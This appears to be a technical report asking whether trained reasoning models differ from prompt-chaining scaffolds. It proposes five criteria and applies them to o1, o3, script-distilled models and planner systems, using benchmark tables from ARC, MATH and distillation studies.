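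The small average differences in the coding studies are not very reassuring for safety, because an attacker can try several scaffolds and keep whichever works best. A tester can't try every scaffold, so a low score shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test. Readers need to know those conditions, including the tools, memory, number of attempts and token limit, to interpret the score.

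Published scores often omit the setup. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, without their setups. GPT-5.6 was run on the setup that discarded its reasoning, while GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% only with the adapter. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the standard setup was 62.7%, so about 37 of the 92 points between the two entries reflect the change of setup.

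## What would count as a step beyond prompt chaining

A high score can come from the model, from its scaffold or from both, so it can't show by itself that a model has moved beyond prompt chaining. A useful standard has to say what the model must do for itself. Here are five candidates:

1. The model chooses the kind and number of its steps, and when to stop, from the problem alone.
2. No script or token cue on the same base model matches it at equal compute.
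3. It solves problems that the base model does not solve in any practical number of attempts.
4. Its strategies appear on kinds of task that were absent from its training.
5. It keeps gaining from more thinking after scripts level off.

The first, third and fifth build on ideas in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025). The fourth comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. The choice of these five, the proposed tests and the verdicts in the table of cases below are this report's own analysis.

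### Choosing the steps

Written solutions usually leave out the work of finding them. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a 2011 olympiad problem about a line that rotates around one point until it hits another, then pivots on that one. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it, because the standard methods fail. Xiang and colleagues call the missing exploration, including failed attempts, checks and changes of direction, the Meta Chain-of-Thought. They propose training models to write it out.

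To test the first criterion, a researcher could pair similar-looking problems so that the standard method works on one but fails halfway through the other. A model that chooses its own steps should change course only on the second, even if the prompt doesn't mention checking. Writing more on harder problems is not enough, because the ordinary models that Xiang and colleagues tested also did that, whatever the prompt.

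The main weakness of this criterion is that it is based only on who makes the choices at run time. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model to respond as if a certain prompt were present, so the prompt is no longer needed. If that prompt contained a plan, the trained model would choose its steps "from the problem alone", even though a person had written them.

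### Beating every script

For the second criterion, script writers could receive the base model, the practice problems used in the training run and a fixed amount of time. Their best script would then be compared with the trained model at several token budgets. Equal compute is important because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the ARC puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than 1,000-fold in efficiency.

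Xiang and colleagues tried to make ordinary models behave like reasoning models by prompting them. Their most elaborate prompt called for up to six attempts and a second check of any confident answer. With this prompt, about 26% of Llama 3.1 70B's solutions included an admission of a mistake or doubt, compared with less than 0.5% with a plain prompt. Accuracy did not reliably improve, and solutions with self-correction were more likely to be wrong, perhaps partly because models correct themselves more often on hard problems. On the easiest problems, the prompt often more than doubled the number of tokens without improving accuracy.

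No experiment can rule out every script. A few failed prompts are weak evidence that the next one will fail, and the work on token cues found that one opening can succeed where ten random ones fail. A researcher can report only that a search of a certain size found no script that matched the trained model.

### Reaching new problems

Xiang and colleagues give two reasons to train a model to search within its own chain of thought. The model could search more efficiently, because it has access to everything it has already tried, and it might discover new ways to reason. In January 2025 they considered the evidence clear for the first reason and weak for the second. One example was a small model trained on written records of searches in the number game Countdown. It solved about 1% of the problems that no hand-written search strategy had solved, and up to 4% after further training. Its overall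 success rate was only comparable to that of the hand-written strategies.

A good test would use problems whose solutions a program can check and sample the base model thousands of times on each. Later experiments of this kind, with string functions and logic circuits, have given stronger evidence of new abilities.

However, a script can also pass this test. In the earlier problem with 20 decisions, the base model gets each decision right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. A script that checks each decision perfectly and prompts the model again after a mistake needs two tries per decision on average, or about 40 short calls in total, which makes the problem solvable without any training. The third criterion can therefore show that a system has a new ability, but not that the ability came from trained reasoning.

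### Carrying strategies to new tasks

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which discusses this definition, quotes his distinction between intelligence as a process and skill as its output. By this standard, a high score on familiar tasks shows only skill.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns the idea into a test using games a system has never seen. To beat the benchmark, the system must use no more actions on average than people do. This measures success at new tasks, but the fourth criterion also requires evidence about strategies. A researcher could look for a known strategy, such as checking a fast program against a slow one, as o3 does, in a field where the model had no such training. Preventing the model from using that strategy should then lower its accuracy.

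*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Outsiders also can't tell which tasks are new to a model without knowing its training data. After early o3 was tested on one of these benchmarks, Chollet wrote on ARC Prize's site that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, he noted that earlier GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% on the same benchmark. But the tested version of o3 had been trained on similar puzzles, and its lower-compute version scored only about 4% in partial testing on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

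### Gaining from longer thought

The fifth criterion requires a graph of accuracy against tokens used, with one curve for the trained model alone and others for scripts run on its base model. The problems must be hard enough that no curve comes near 100%, where a system has little room to improve.

The nearest published comparison is a graph from DeepSeek that Xiang and colleagues discuss. R1's long chains made better use of few tokens than a majority vote among parallel attempts, but with many tokens the vote could outperform a single long chain. The votes came from versions of the same model during training, so the graph doesn't compare R1 with a script run on its base model.

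A single chain has to end when the context window is full, but a script can keep making new calls until the budget runs out. Huang and Yang's proof-checking scaffold got around Gemini's thinking limit this way. At very large budgets, the fifth criterion may therefore favour scripts for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

### Identical transcripts

Suppose a script and a trained model produce exactly the same text on 500 test problems. Any measure based on that text, such as accuracy, length or the number of corrections, will be the same for both. Inspecting the software would reveal a list of prompts only in the script, but a model's parameters can also hold a fixed routine, so the lack of a list doesn't show that the model can do more than follow a routine.

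Only new problems can show whether a model directs its own reasoning or has learned only the script's routine. Suppose the script has six prompts and all 500 problems need six steps. The next problem contains a contradiction that becomes clear at the third step. The script will still continue to the fourth step, as will a model that has learned only the routine. A model that directs its own reasoning can stop and point out the contradiction.

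Adding more problems of the same kind has limited value. If the two systems would differ on 0.6% of such problems, there is still about a 5% chance that a sample of 500 would show no difference (0.994^500). The 500 matching transcripts also don't show how much the systems might differ on other kinds of problems.

*DCAS* (2026) recommends a practical version of this test for coding agents, which is to evaluate every model in at least one unfamiliar scaffold. It notes that most published scores come from one scaffold, usually the one used in the model's training.

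### Training on a script's transcripts

In the second thought experiment, a developer trains a model on a script's transcripts until the model no longer needs the script. This is no longer prompt chaining, because no outside program directs the steps. But the strategy came from the script's author, and the model may or may not be able to depart from it.

Researchers have tried several forms of training models on answers from scripted prompts. In 2024, they applied one method, System 2 distillation, to Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. A program ran a script repeatedly on questions without known answers and kept an answer only if the runs agreed. It then discarded the intermediate steps and trained the model to give the answer directly. One script prompted the model to rephrase the question, then prompted it again to answer.

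The first two rows of this table show the results with that script. The other rows come from later studies.

| Task | Model alone | Model with script | Trained model without script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Predicting criminal charges | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 30.1% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
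| Competition mathematics | About 31% | 43.6% | About 36% |

(The figures for criminal charges are F1 scores, which combine missed and false predictions on a scale of 0 to 100.)

On the last-letter task, the trained model did far better than the script it had learned from. This was partly because it was trained on selected, consistent answers. Without that selection, accuracy fell to 87.5%. Practice on the task also helped, since training on consistent answers that the model had given without a script raised accuracy to 69.5%.

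Without written steps, the trained model did poorly on GSM8K's word problems. This fits the limit on how many computations a transformer can do in sequence before it writes anything. Even where the method worked, the result was not trained reasoning as defined here, because the model no longer wrote any steps to choose among.

Later studies kept the steps. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, used a mathematics script with one prompt for a plan and another for the solution. During training, Qwen3-8B writes a solution without being given a plan. A frozen copy of the model, given a plan, calculates a probability for each next token, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's.

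The trained model solved an average of 69.5% of problems within eight attempts across four competition tests. With the script added back, it solved 69.1%, so the script no longer helped. The trained model also solved about 12.5% of the problems that the original model had failed both with and without the script. But the plans used in training came from reference solutions, which the script doesn't normally have, so the model learned from more than the script. Zhao and colleagues reported each method's best score during training, which makes small differences between methods unreliable.

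Zhao and colleagues' results on criminal charges show a risk of this kind of training. The script for that task had supplied similar past cases. After training, the model cited a specific past case in 39 of 40 sampled answers, although the prompt contained none. They conclude that the model had learned the form of the reasoning but not the contents of the case collection. If so, it may have invented some of the cases it cited.

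In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to follow a travel-booking flowchart, using about 1,900 conversations based on it. After training, the model needed only a one-line description of its role. It scored slightly higher than the same model run with a script on all five quality ratings, but failed in 5.5% of conversations, compared with 4.5% for the scripted model. Some of the improvement may come from imitating the style of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model that wrote the training conversations. Changing the procedure requires retraining the model, which Dennis and colleagues say takes 30 to 50 minutes.

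A fixed routine can also do harm. *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent* (2026) moves the methods of a team of data-analysis agents into one agent. It found that the team's order of steps helps on some tasks but prevents the agent from reaching valid solutions on others. Its method always keeps the useful tools and knowledge, but keeps the order only if a measured rule predicts that it will help.

### Scripts that are too large to absorb

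*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports the mathematics result in the last row of the table. Its script arranges calls to Qwen3-1.7B in a tree. The lowest calls write separate solutions, and each higher call combines several of them into a new one. The script scored 43.6% with 85 calls. The same model, trained to write a whole transcript in one go, levelled off near 36%. Training more of its parameters made little difference, but a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

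Gai and colleagues also prove a limit for an idealised case, the earlier problem of finding a route through one-way streets. A program can solve it by keeping a list of the places it has reached and asking the model only whether a street leads from one place to another. Under a standard conjecture, a transformer can't solve it alone for every street network if its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Longer chains remove this limit, so the proof applies only to models that must fit a long search into a short text.

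Zhao and colleagues found that their model no longer needed its script, while Gai and colleagues found that theirs still did. Script size is a likely reason, since Zhao and colleagues' script made two calls and Gai and colleagues' made 85. When the trees were small, Gai and colleagues' model also recovered most of the gain. The training methods differed too, as Zhao and colleagues corrected a larger model's own attempts token by token, while Gai and colleagues had a small model imitate finished transcripts. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues found that ordinary models do badly when they must rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating someone else's, whereas reasoning models can shorten their own reasoning and still solve hard problems.

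### A trained planner with nine strategies

*rSIM* (Chen, Li and Niu, 2025) describes a system that is hard to classify. A small planner model reads the problem and the steps so far, then picks one of nine strategies that people wrote as prompts, such as breaking up the problem, reflecting on the work or stopping. A second model, the reasoner, follows that strategy to write the next step. Both models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the planner for right answers and for ending with the stop strategy, and penalises it for relying too much on one strategy.

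A trained planner can also guide a model that it was not trained with. On MATH, Llama 3.3 70B scored 77.0% alone, 79.1% with an untrained 3-billion-parameter planner, and 86.3% with a trained planner of the same size. The reasoner was the same each time, so the seven-point gain over the untrained planner came from training the planner to choose better. Llama scored 84.0% with an untrained 70-billion-parameter planner.

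The strategies themselves seem to matter most for very small models. When Chen and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which initially showed none of the strategies, its reward rose to about 0.3 and then fell to zero. Its training succeeded with a planner. But the paper overstates one result when it describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a planner of the same size as close to the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model with its planner scored 57.0% on MATH, and the larger model scored 77.0%.

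*rSIM* is a scaffold, because software outside the reasoner inserts the prompts, but it isn't a script, because nobody fixed their order in advance. Whether it meets the first criterion depends on whether "the model" means the reasoner alone or the reasoner and the planner together. The two together choose the order and number of steps and when to stop, but the planner can only pick from nine given strategies.

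### The criteria applied to five cases

In this table, o1-ioi means the model together with its hand-written selection procedure.

| Criterion | o1 | o3 | o1-ioi | Base model with a token cue | Model trained on a script's transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chooses its own steps | Met: by OpenAI's account, it writes one chain from start to finish | Met: it writes each chain itself, even if a program chooses among them | Not met: a program splits the problem into subtasks | Met: the cue contains no plan | Untested: it may only repeat the author's routine |
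| 2. No script matches it | Untested: OpenAI has not released its base model | Untested: OpenAI has not released its base model | Untested: nobody has run rival scripts on its base model | Not met: it is itself a cue on the base model | Untested: studies compared it only with its own script, with mixed results |
| 3. Solves new problems | Untested: outsiders can't sample its base model | Untested: its olympiad lead over o1-ioi rests on six problems | Untested: outsiders can't sample its base model | Not met: success after a cue counts as elicitation | Untested: it solved some, but the base model had few attempts |
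| 4. Strategies carry over | Untested: its training tasks are secret | Untested: it had practised on ARC puzzles before the ARC test | Untested: its published results cover only programming | Untested: the main results are in mathematics, which mid-training covered | Untested: it lagged behind its script even on altered versions of familiar puzzles |
| 5. Gains after scripts level off | Untested: it gains from more thinking, but there is no matching curve for scripts | Untested: the extra compute on ARC went into more samples, not longer chains | Untested: the extra compute went into more submissions | Untested: the cue studies tried no scripts of several prompts | Not met: with larger trees, the script kept improving and the model did not |

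Eighteen of the 25 entries are "untested", largely because OpenAI has not released its base models or training data. Open models provide better evidence. The Llama model that learned to combine string functions comes closest to meeting both the third and fourth criteria, since it solved combinations that had been out of practical reach and the skill carried over to Countdown.

### Conflicts between the criteria

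A base model with a token cue directs its own reasoning but has no new ability, so it meets the first criterion and fails the third. A search script with a good checker fails the first because an outside program directs the work, but it meets the third because it can solve a problem that the model alone would get right about once in a million attempts.

A model can meet some of these criteria and fail others. If a trained model beats every known script at 10,000 tokens per problem but loses to one at a million, it meets the second criterion at the smaller budget but fails the fifth. A model can also meet only one of the third and fourth criteria, since training on hard problems in one field may produce new solutions there but no benefit elsewhere.

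The first criterion is the most relevant to whether o1 is a form of prompt chaining, which is a question about who directs the steps. The second is more useful to a developer deciding whether to train a model or write a script. Each criterion also suggests a different meaning for the word "scaffolding":

| Deciding criterion | What "scaffolding" would mean |
|---|---|
| 1. Chooses its own steps | Anything outside the model that makes decisions for it, which includes a flowchart but not a chain of thought |
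| 2. No script matches it | A substitute for training, wherever a script does as well at the same cost |
| 3. Solves new problems | A possible source of new ability, since search and checking can put more problems within reach |
| 4. Strategies carry over | Support that someone has to rebuild for each kind of task |
| 5. Gains after scripts level off | A way to continue working beyond the limits of a single chain |

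Zhao and colleagues use "scaffolding" in the builder's sense of a temporary support that comes down when the building can stand without it. The word suits their two-prompt script, which the trained model no longer needed. It suits tools less well, because they accept that training can't replace live access to outside information. A model will still need tools for that access, however well it reasons.
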